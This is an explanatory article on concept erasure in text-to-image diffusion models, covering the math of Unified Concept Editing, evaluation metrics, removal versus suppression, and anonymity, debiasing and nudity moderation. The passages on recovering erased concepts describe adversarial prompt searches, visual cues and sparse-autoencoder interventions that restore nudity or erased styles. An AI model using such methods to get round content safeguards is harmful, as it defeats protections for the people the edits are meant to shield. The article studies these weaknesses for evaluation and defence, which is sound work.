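# Concept erasure in generative models: anonymity, bias mitigation and abuse prevention

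## What it means to erase a concept from an image generator

Concept erasure means changing a generative model, usually one that makes images from text, so that it no longer produces a chosen thing. People want this for different reasons. A woman may want a model to stop producing recognisable pictures of her when someone types her name. A user who asks for a hundred chief executives and gets nearly all men may want that bias reduced. A developer building a school app on such a model may need to prevent it from producing sexual images, even when a pupil deliberately tries to get them.

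Researchers call all three jobs concept erasure, and some do all three with one technique. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) removed artists' styles, evened out gender and race in pictures of professions, and made nudity less likely, all with the same kind of edit to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The three people would still reject one another's results. Making a model unable to depict men would not resolve the complaint about chief executives, and the school needs nudity blocked even for users who keep trying to get around the block.

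A fourth common aim is to protect copyright and artistic style, because artists object when a model imitates their work. This aim raises questions of ownership that the other three do not. It has also supplied many of the field's test cases, so Van Gogh often appears even in experiments whose purpose is unrelated to his work.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most of the evidence is about diffusion models, especially Stable Diffusion, a family of freely downloadable models. During training, the network receives real images with random noise added and learns to estimate the added noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it estimates.

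A text encoder turns the user's prompt into a text embedding, which is a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder does more than look up each word. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generated images from the encoder's intermediate layers and found that uncommon concepts took shape gradually, over more layers than common ones.

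The denoising happens on a compressed version of the image, which was the main idea of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A separate network compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Working on the smaller grid saves a great deal of computing because the model runs many times for each picture, from 25 to 1,000 steps in the systems of that period.

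At each step the network estimates the noise and takes some of it away. It makes the estimate twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write this as

$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t,c)=\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big[\Phi(z_t,c)-\Phi(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

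where $z_t$ is the noisy grid at step $t$, $c$ is the text embedding, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $\alpha$, a number above one, sets how hard the prompt pulls. The name for this is classifier-free guidance. It matters for erasure because anything that can pull a picture towards a prompt can also push it away from one.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention. Each region of the half-finished image produces a query, a list of numbers that describes what is there so far. Each token of the prompt produces a key and a value, which the model gets by multiplying the token's embedding by two learned matrices. The model compares every query with every key, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and gives each region the correspondingly weighted mix of values:

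$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. In the prompt "a chief executive at a desk", the key for "executive" closely matches the query where a face is forming. That region therefore receives mostly the value for "executive", which carries what the model associates with the word, such as a suit, grey hair and quite possibly a man. A word contributes its value wherever its key matches the query. Gandikota and colleagues changed what words do to a picture by editing the two matrices that produce the keys and values, leaving the rest of the network untouched.

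Newer models use different designs. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion was a U-Net, which shrinks the image representation and then expands it again. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Some of these, such as PixArt-α, keep separate cross-attention layers. FLUX processes text and image in separate branches and merges them through shared attention. Many newer models also replace the random denoising path with a deterministic one, a technique called flow matching. Others don't use denoising and instead generate the image token by token, as a chatbot generates text. In mid-2025, *EAR* (2025) described erasure methods for these models as still scarce. Kim and Qi point out that developers have to adapt or redesign erasure methods that fine-tune the image network when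 its structure changes, so a good result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak evidence about a model with a different structure.

### What counts as a concept

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) defines a concept as a semantically meaningful unit that a model can generate, with examples ranging from the Eiffel Tower to freedom and violence. In other words, a concept is anything a model can depict and a person can name or describe, such as a person, an object, a style, an attribute or a type of content. *TRACE* (2025) uses a more practical test, counting a model as knowing a concept if adding the concept's word to the prompt significantly changes the images. This is easy to check, but it ties the concept to a word. For the woman in the opening example, blocking her name would not be enough if a description of her still produced her face.

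An edit involves up to three sorts of concept. The target concept is the one that the edit should change or remove. The destination concept is what the model should produce in its place. Preserved concepts are those whose depiction the edit should leave alone. For the woman, the target is her likeness, the destination might be "a woman", and the preserved concepts would include other women, especially those who share her first name. (Some papers use "target" for what is here the destination, which makes them confusing to read side by side.)

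Erasing a concept damages some of the remaining concepts more than others, so the choice of which to preserve matters. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erased concepts one at a time and checked the effect on the rest. The harm was mostly limited to concepts related in meaning to the erased one. The two exceptions, "bell cote" and "oboe", got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model had generated these two correctly only about 60% of the time, against nearly 100% for the others. The concepts most at risk are therefore those related to the target and those the model already generated unreliably.

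Erasure methods assume that concepts are at least partly separable inside the network, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, though a model does not store them as separate files. The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Earlier work found that in early Stable Diffusion, one layer of the text encoder controlled many visual attributes, while information about them was spread widely across the U-Net. Building on this work in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) could not find such a layer in the text encoder of SDXL, a later model.

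They then tested whether an artist's style would vanish if most cross-attention layers received "in the style of" that artist and a handful received only "in the style of painting". In SDXL, changing the prompt for three adjacent layers out of 70 was enough. In DeepFloyd, the right layers depended on the prompt, with the British monarch controlled from layer 6 and the US president from layer 12. Zarei and colleagues ran a similar test on transformers. In PixArt-α, changing four blocks (groups of layers) removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists they tried, but Picasso typically took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh around twelve.

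These experiments change the input to a layer, so they show where a concept enters the image, which may not be where the model stores everything it learned about that concept. They still give developers a sensible place to edit, and they explain why the same edit can work well for one artist and poorly for another.

### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest point at which developers can intervene is before training, by leaving the unwanted images out of the training data. This is expensive for a large model, and Gandikota and colleagues write that removing one kind of undesired content can expose another, and that filtering toxic material can introduce new biases.

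A developer can fine-tune a trained model, meaning train it a little further, typically until its noise estimate for the target matches the original model's estimate for the destination. Some methods get their training signal by running guidance in reverse. A closed-form edit also changes the weights, but it computes the new values directly from a formula, which takes under a minute with the method of Gandikota and colleagues. Developers can also leave the weights alone and steer each picture during generation by altering the guidance or the text embedding. They can add a small module to the network, or swap in a text encoder that no longer responds to the target. The new encoder then also works in other models that use the same encoder. Filters work outside the model. An input filter rejects or rewrites prompts, and an output filter examines the finished picture. The standard Stable Diffusion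 code includes an output filter that returns a black image when it detects an unsafe picture.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, sort methods by whether they change the model's parameters. This distinction matters most when considering who holds the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. For example, Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, released their model's code and weights and contrasted it with "black-box" generators. Users of a closed-weight model see only a prompt box and the resulting picture, and the provider runs everything in between.

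A provider of a closed model can therefore rely on filters and steering, to the extent that they work, because users cannot switch them off. With an open-weight model, both run as code on the user's own computer, and Gandikota and colleagues note how easily people disable such filters. An edit to the weights is part of the file users download. However, it does not affect copies of the original model downloaded earlier, and anyone with the edited weights can train the model further to try to restore the concept. For the woman who wants her likeness removed, whether the weights have been released may matter more than which editing method the company picks.

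### How researchers measure the result

The most direct way to measure erasure is with a classifier, a program that labels whether a picture contains the concept. Erasing ability is the share of test images from which the target is absent, and retaining ability is the share in which a concept that should survive still appears correctly. Published names for these quantities are inconsistent. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports a forgetting success rate, the share of images without the concept, so higher is better. The "erasure success rate" in Kim and Qi's survey counts images in which the classifier still finds the concept, so lower is better, despite the name. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses ASR for the classifier's accuracy after erasure divided by its accuracy before, while *Concept Acupuncturist* uses ASR for the share of adversarial prompts that bring the concept back.

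Each of these figures depends on the accuracy of its classifier. Feng and colleagues formally define forgetting a concept using an ideal detector that never errs, but no such detector exists. A classifier also assesses only images, and Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* that a concept's absence from the outputs does not establish its removal from the model.

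CLIP score measures whether an image matches its prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, passed the image and the text through CLIP, which gives an embedding $v$ for the image and $c$ for the text, and took the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),0)$$

The factor 2.5 only stretches the scale, since the observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4. Erasure papers often drop it and report the cosine times 100, so a score of 31 is normal for a working model. Researchers want a high score on ordinary prompts and a low one when they compare the pictures with the target's name. An average over ordinary prompts is a poor measure of how well the model still handles concepts close to the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) therefore added a separate measure to check, for example, that a model can still produce a camera after guns have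 been erased.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares groups of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, ran real and generated images through an image-recognition network, computed the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of its internal features for each group, and measured the distance between the two:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

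The subscript $w$ marks the real images, and a lower FID is better. Because FID describes a whole group of images, it would hardly change if one person's face disappeared from the model. It also depends heavily on the number of images, so small differences on a few hundred images are best ignored. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) gives the same unedited model an FID of 115.27 on 480 captions and 21.32 on 10,000, while its CLIP score barely changes (30.85 and 30.87). After erasing nudity, the paper's own method seems to improve on the unedited model on the small sample, with an FID of 108.99, but is slightly worse on the large one, at 21.70.

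LPIPS measures how much an individual image has changed. It compares the internal features of image-recognition networks rather than counting changed pixels, because blurring a photograph alters each pixel only a little but makes the photograph look very different. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced the measure in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, and used 484,000 human judgments of similarity to test and calibrate it. In erasure work, researchers give the original and edited models the same prompt and starting noise, then compare the two pictures. A low LPIPS is good for preserved concepts, but it would be a bad sign for the chief executives, because turning some of the men into women has to change the picture.

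Gandikota and colleagues erased more and more artists from a model, tested it on ordinary photo captions, and reported three of these measures together.

| Artists erased | LPIPS (lower means less change) | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
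| 500 | 0.44 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

With up to 50 artists erased, the individual pictures differ more and more from the originals, but the other two columns hardly change, so the new pictures fit the captions about as well and look about as realistic. At 100, the match with the captions begins to worsen. By 500 the model has broken down, though LPIPS shows this less than the other columns do, rising only from 0.30 to 0.44.

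## Removing information from a model and suppressing it in the output

A woman who wants an image model to stop depicting her might object that the company that built it trained on her photographs without asking, or she might object to the pictures of her that the model now produces. Fixing either problem can leave the other unsolved. Researchers in machine unlearning, a field that grew out of legal requests to delete personal data, now work on both problems and often use the same word for them.

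Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish removal from suppression. Removal means taking away the effect that particular training data had on a model, as if the developer had never used them. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, regardless of what the model still contains. They count edits to a trained model's weights as suppression, along with filters, because such edits don't guarantee that the influence of the training data is gone. By this definition, nearly every concept erasure method is a suppression method.

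### Retraining as the gold standard

Training on a photograph slightly changes a great many of a model's weights. The same weights also carry the effects of other pictures, so nobody can isolate the photograph's effect and subtract it. The dependable way to remove that effect is to take the photograph out of the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard and compare methods that need less computation against it.

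Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper about language models, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this goal, which they state formally. A method achieves it, at least approximately, if

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, and $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch on everything except the data to forget. $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models a procedure could produce, Dist measures the distance between two distributions, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The formula compares distributions because training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different weights. Since the formula only requires these distributions to be close, a perfect unlearning method should leave the model able to draw the woman if the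 retrained model still can.

That often happens when similar data remain. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a model that has learned to recognise shapes. If a developer retrains it without two of its many circles, it still recognises those two because it learned the shape from the other circles. It may fail to recognise a deleted star if the data contained few others. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for the goal of matching a model retrained without specific examples, and "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of matching a model trained without any example of the concept. Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" for the narrower goal. A developer may be unable to identify every example of a concept such as nudity, in which case they cannot build the comparison model exactly.

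Leaving a whole category of pictures out of the training data has also removed it only partly from the output. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its training data, in an effort that took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested the model on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark for inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the resulting pictures, compared with 796 from the earlier version 1.4. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that version 2.1, which also had filtered training data, still produces nudity. These results don't show whether explicit pictures slipped past the filter or the model learned to produce nudity from the pictures that remained.

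Feng and colleagues reject retraining as a gold standard for generative models because it costs too much, separate runs give inconsistent results, and the remaining data may resemble the deleted data. The inconsistency is a weaker objection than it seems, since the formal definition already compares distributions, though estimating a distribution requires many retrained models and so adds to the cost. The resemblance is more serious because a developer can retrain, meet the definition exactly, and still have a model that generates the content someone complained about.

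### Five mismatches between goals and methods

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people hope unlearning will achieve and what the methods do. The most basic is that suppressing a model's output is not a substitute for removing information from the model. A company that blocks a woman's name still has a model trained on her photographs, and an unusual prompt may still produce an image of her face. If a law requires the company to take the photographs out of the training data, the block will probably not satisfy it.

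Removing information from a model's training data does not guarantee that the model won't output it. A developer can delete every document that contains a certain phone number and retrain, and the model may still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can produce something that closely resembles Mickey Mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse". Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted images of him, but they do include people's own photographs in which he appears, for instance from Disney World.

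The developer has to decide how much to remove. If only the copyrighted images of Spiderman are removed, images of people dressed as Spiderman for Halloween remain. Removing comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might well prevent the model from generating Spiderman, but it would also ruin the model for almost everything else.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models and collected short passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly matched, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the passages the models could still complete had near-duplicates or overlapping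 fragments elsewhere in the data, or followed an easily guessed pattern, such as counting. Removing a person's photographs poses the same difficulty, since the web may hold several crops of one picture and a dozen others from the same party.

Removing information from a model also does not guarantee that it stays out of the outputs. Researchers usually judge unlearning by prompting the model and checking what it produces, but users can supply information of their own in their prompts. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one man's data but keeps the data of people similar to him. A user types in the man's address and some demographic details, and the model infers his state of health from what it learned about the others.

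Even full control over a model's outputs would not control how people use them. For example, a user who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule might ask a chatbot about one reaction. The answer is harmless by itself but could help complete the recipe. Image models have the same problem, since an ordinary portrait of someone could end up on a fake dating profile.

The remaining mismatch is that suppression can block more than its target. Suppressing Spiderman may also suppress parodies of him, which copyright law can permit, and other superheroes who wear similar colours.

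An output filter can block Spiderman only if it can recognise him, which most likely means someone trained it on pictures of him. A company could therefore remove Spiderman from the image model and still need to keep information about him in the filter. Bogen and colleagues mention that when Facebook tried to stop intimate images from spreading without consent, it asked users to upload the images they were worried about. A filter for the woman's face would likewise require the company to hold some record of it, even though she has asked the company to forget her.

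### Which goal each aim calls for

When someone seeks anonymity, the choice between removal and suppression depends on their complaint. A request to delete personal data calls for removal. If the complaint is that the company never had consent to use the person's photographs, suppressing the model's outputs might not be a relevant remedy. But removal is hard, because the company has to find the person among a huge number of images and decide what to do with family photographs that show other people and street scenes where the person is in the background.

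Misuse of her likeness calls for suppression. European law offers a precedent from search engines. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google should stop showing certain links to people in the EU who search for a person's name, without necessarily requiring it to delete the underlying information. (Whether a model counts as anonymous under European law is a separate question with its own test.)

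Abuse prevention mostly calls for suppression, because the concern is what users will generate. But a developer who finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the training data has reason to remove it even if the model never reproduces it, because the images are harmful in themselves. Bogen and colleagues describe removal in such cases as potentially "necessary (but still not sufficient)". Even after removal, a model can combine permitted images into a forbidden one.

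Debiasing aims to change how often something appears, not to make it disappear, so it fits neither removal nor suppression. Feng and colleagues report that some researchers still use debiasing tasks to test unlearning methods. Suppression scoring doesn't suit these tasks because it always treats a lower count of the target as better, so a model that never drew a male chief executive would score best. Retraining without the pictures of male executives could produce the same model. A debiasing method needs a proportion to aim for, which the definitions of removal and suppression don't provide.

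### What remains inside an edited model

If an erasure method only suppresses a concept, the concept might still be in the weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) looked for such remaining knowledge in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They point out that a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters, so an unrelated picture in response to a prompt for the concept is poor evidence that the model has lost it. They distinguish between avoidance and destruction. Avoidance steers the model away from the concept when the prompt asks for it, but much of the model's ability to draw it may survive. Destruction makes the model unlikely to produce the concept under any conditions.

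One study applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, for ten kinds of object and three artists' styles, and then tried to bring each concept back without changing the edited weights. Some tests searched automatically for inputs that would trigger the concept. Others supplied part of a picture as a cue, or added randomness during generation. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over the 13 concepts. For the unedited model, the figure was about 78%. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

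| Method | What it changes | Plain prompt | After input search | With a visual cue | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention, by formula | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention, by fine-tuning | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | Cross-attention, by repeated formula | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | Other layers, by fine-tuning | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
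| STEREO | Fine-tuning against hostile prompts | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | Learns the concept, then reverses the change | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | Makes the concept less likely directly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

On plain prompts, all seven methods appear to erase the concept. After the search, UCE (the closed-form method from *Unified Concept Editing*) produces the concept almost as often as the unedited model. Every method that kept accuracy on unrelated concepts above 70% still produced the erased concept in at least 30% of pictures after the search. The methods that resisted the search did much more damage to unrelated concepts.

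Resistance to one test did not guarantee resistance to another. A model erased with Task Vector withstood the search but filled in the missing part of a Van Gogh painting recognisably. With STEREO, the visual cue brought the concept back in only 3.2% of pictures, but a slightly more developed cue raised this to 21.2%. In some cases, such as churches, adding randomness brought the concept back where the searches had failed. Lu and colleagues conclude that the line between avoidance and destruction is not absolute.

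A recovered picture is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests feed information into the model. The visual cue, for instance, came from a picture that the unedited model had started, so it already carried traces of the concept. The cue can't be the whole explanation, or gradient ascent would have failed the test too. But the model edited with gradient ascent gets only about half of unrelated concepts right, so it may just be bad at finishing pictures, in which case its good score would reflect damage more than clean deletion.

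Shi and colleagues audited concept erasure by intervening inside the network. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each concept, they compared the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differed only in that concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They picked features whose response had weakened after the edit and added the original model's response back while the edited model generated new scenes. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features.

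The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a total of 78 combinations. Eleven had too few usable images to test. In 40 of the other 67, the researchers counted the concept as recovered, meaning the intervention beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. Recovery was common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 combinations) and much less common for artistic styles, copyrighted characters and logos (14 of 39).

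These figures probably overstate how often the technique works. Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing where to intervene, and the count of 40 includes any combination that passed under either rule, while the rules separately gave 22 and 37. The image detectors also sometimes gave credit for fragments, such as cat fur without a cat. When the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images for one combination, cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, against none for the control. The rate for that combination in the main experiment was 76%. Human raters judged the method more favorably, finding both the cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 intervention images, against 1 of 20 controls. In a small trial on the newer model FLUX, the intervention did only slightly better than the control (11 of 48 against 8 of 48).

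A simpler intervention, which did worse on objects, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, so the low figure for styles does not show that erasure deleted them. Recovery does not prove that a concept was still stored either, because the researchers took the restored pattern from the original model, and that pattern could make the concept appear even when the prompt didn't mention it. The researchers say that how much information remains after erasure is unresolved.

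Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, found something similar in image classifiers. They tested 12 unlearning methods and, for most of them, could restore most of the supposedly forgotten information. Those methods had changed the classifier's final decision but largely preserved the features it was based on. This intervention also drew on the original model's activity, so the same doubt applies. I think that these studies make complete deletion implausible for the gentler editing methods, and that nobody can yet say how much any method deletes.

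### When suppression is enough

Erasure researchers can reasonably reply that they never set out to remove training data. Xie and colleagues write that erasure and unlearning have different roles, and present erasure as a practical way to stop a model from expressing unsafe concepts without retraining it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues likewise said in 2023 that their target was a concept the model might have learned from a large and unknown set of images. But they also claimed that their method, ESD, removed concepts permanently and that users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights. Lu and colleagues' results for the two versions of ESD, 65.9% and 31.8% after the search, contradict that claim.

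Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is useful but ask researchers to call it suppression. They argue that its boundaries are a matter of policy. A request to "forget Stephen King" could cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them or the film adaptations, and no dataset can determine which. Bogen and colleagues also partly agree with the erasure researchers. They suspect that suppression is often what people actually want, and expect that reasonable efforts may satisfy some laws even when the results are imperfect.

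Suppressing the woman's likeness inside the weights could be enough if the company keeps the model on its own servers. The most effective search in Lu and colleagues' study and all of Shi and colleagues' interventions need access to the model's internals, which users who can only enter prompts don't have. Editing the weights also avoids keeping a record of her face in a permanent filter, but it would not satisfy a request to delete her photographs from the training data.

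Abuse prevention has stricter requirements because some users will keep trying to recover the erased concept. A search limited to text still brought the concept back in 26.8% of pictures with UCE and 3.7% with STEREO, and anyone can enter the resulting text as a prompt. A provider of a closed model can watch for such attempts. Once the weights are public, users can also apply methods that work on the model's internals, so editing the weights mainly makes recovery harder. Even fully effective suppression is no substitute for removal when the training images are illegal.

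For debiasing, the original knowledge can stay in the model, since a user who asks for a male chief executive should still get one. The developer needs an edit that changes the default proportions across the many ways people describe the same job.

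## One editing formula for erasing, rebalancing and moderating

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), published by Gandikota and colleagues in 2023, can use the same calculation to erase a concept or change how often it appears. The developer provides a list of concepts to edit, a list to preserve, and the output that each edited concept should produce after the edit. Only the form of this target output differs between erasing an artist, balancing pictures of doctors and toning down nudity.

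### The objective and its solution

UCE edits the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer. Both edits work the same way, so it is enough to follow one matrix, $W^{\text{old}}$ before the edit and $W$ after it. The set $E$ holds the concepts to edit, with embeddings $c_i$, and the set $P$ holds the preserved concepts, with embeddings $c_j$. For each edited concept, the developer chooses a destination value $v_i^*$, which is the output the matrix should now give for it. The new matrix is the one that minimises

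$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their destination values, and the second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved from their old outputs. Because the expression is quadratic in $W$, it reaches its minimum where its derivative is zero:

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^T+\sum_{c_j\in P}(Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j)c_j^T=0$$

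The solution is shorter in matrix form. Let the columns of $C_E$ be the embeddings of the edited concepts, the columns of $D$ their destination values, and the columns of $C_P$ the embeddings of the preserved concepts. Moving everything that contains $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse then gives

$$W=\big(D\,C_E^{T}+W^{\text{old}}C_P\,C_P^{T}\big)\big(C_E\,C_E^{T}+C_P\,C_P^{T}\big)^{-1}$$

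The first bracket pairs each embedding with its target output, which is a new output for edited concepts and the original output for preserved ones. The second bracket contains only the embeddings, and its inverse corrects for overlap between them. Without this correction, the edits for two artists with similar embeddings would add up, and both would overshoot their targets.

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings cover every direction in the embedding space, which a short list cannot do. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add a preservation term along each axis of the space. These extra terms pull the whole matrix towards its old values. TIME, the earlier method they built on, had only this general pull, and Gandikota and colleagues warn that using it to make doctors female might also affect teachers. UCE lets the developer protect teachers by adding them to its list of preserved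 concepts.

### Three kinds of destination

The three aims differ only in the destination value.

| Aim | Example of a target | Destination value |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | An artist's name | $W^{\text{old}}c_*$, where $c_*$ is another concept, such as "art" |
| Debiasing | "doctor" | $W^{\text{old}}(c_i+\alpha_1a_1+\dots+\alpha_pa_p)$, where the $a$'s are attributes, such as "male" and "female" |
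| Moderation | "nudity" | $W^{\text{old}}c_0$, where $c_0$ is the empty prompt |

After an erasing edit, the artist's name affects the image the way "art" did before the edit. Moderation is mathematically the same edit, except that it maps the concept to an empty prompt. It also weakens classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, because that difference is smaller when "nudity" has nearly the same effect as no prompt.

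Debiasing differs from erasing and moderating because the destination still contains the target. The edited embedding for "doctor" still represents a doctor, but the weights $\alpha$ push it towards some attributes or away from others. The formula does not supply those weights. It changes the output for "doctor" in the same way for every picture, but the random starting noise still affects who appears, so the developer has to generate trial pictures, count the results, adjust the weights and solve again.

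### A worked example in two dimensions

An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, but two are enough to show what the edit does. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that every concept's output equals its embedding. The target is $(1,0)$, its destination value is $(0,1)$, and the one preserved concept is $(0.6,0.8)$. The formula gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\1.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\1&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

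This matrix sends the target exactly to $(0,1)$ and leaves the preserved concept unchanged. But a neighbour at $(0.8,0.6)$, which the developer did not list, moves to $(0.45,0.95)$.

For a debiasing edit, the destination value might be $(1,0.3)$, which keeps the target and adds a little of an attribute along the second axis. The new matrix then has rows $(1,0)$ and $(0.3,0.775)$.

| Concept | Before | After erasing | After debiasing |
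|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.3) |
| Preserved | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Unlisted neighbour | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.8, 0.705) |

The neighbour's embedding equals 0.35 times the target's plus 0.75 times the preserved concept's. Since the preserved concept does not move, the neighbour always moves by 35% of the target's shift. Debiasing moves the neighbour less here only because it moves the target less.

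This side effect can be harmful or useful, depending on the aim. If the target is a woman's name and the neighbour is another woman's similar name, the edit damages the second woman's likeness. If the target is "nudity" and the neighbour is "undressed", a developer of a school app would want the neighbour to move much further than 35%. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the developer has to add the second woman's name to the list of concepts to preserve and "undressed" to the list of concepts to edit.

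The example also makes the formula look better than it is, because it leaves out the general pull towards the old matrix. Adding that pull with a weight of 0.1 moves the target only to about $(0.13,0.87)$, while the preserved concept drifts to about $(0.53,0.87)$. The solution is now a compromise that meets neither goal exactly. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that a preserved concept must take at least a certain share of the target's shift, and that this share grows with the overlap between the two. Putting a concept on the preserved list therefore reduces the damage to it but does not rule it out.

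### All three aims in one model

Gandikota and colleagues also erased artists' styles, debiased professions and moderated nudity in a single model. Their illustration of the combined edit has 100 styles and 35 professions. They scored gender balance from 0 (an even split) to 1 (every picture shows the same gender). The combined model averaged 0.27, compared with 0.22 for a model edited only for gender and 0.67 for the original. For a single profession, 0.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 pictures showed the same gender, and 0.67 would mean about 84.

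The combined model also produced 58% fewer nude pictures than the original. Moderating nudity alone reduced them by 49%, so adding the other edits did not weaken the moderation and may have helped it through spillover. The fine-tuning method ESD-u reduced nude pictures by 64% but changed ordinary pictures more. On everyday captions, its LPIPS distance from the original model was 0.23, compared with 0.12 for UCE's nudity edit.

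These results show that the edits can coexist, at least for gender and nudity. The researchers give no comparable score for how well the styles stayed erased. Moving from about 84 pictures in 100 to 64 is real progress on bias, though still short of balance. The nudity result is less useful in practice, since a school could hardly accept a model that still produces 42% of the nude pictures it used to.

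The number of edits is also limited. In the test on artists, the model worked fairly well until about 100 erasures but had broken down by 500. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general ability to make images.

The shrinking number of preserved artists may also explain the result. The test used a pool of 1,000 artists and preserved everyone it did not erase, so 500 erasures left 500 artists on the preserved list and 1,000 left none. Each additional erasure removed a requirement that the old matrix already met and added one that it did not. In a separate test, the researchers erased only ten artists and varied how many they preserved. Artists on neither list were almost unaffected only when at least 500 others were preserved, so the length of the preserved list matters even when a developer erases very few concepts.

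### Choosing the destination

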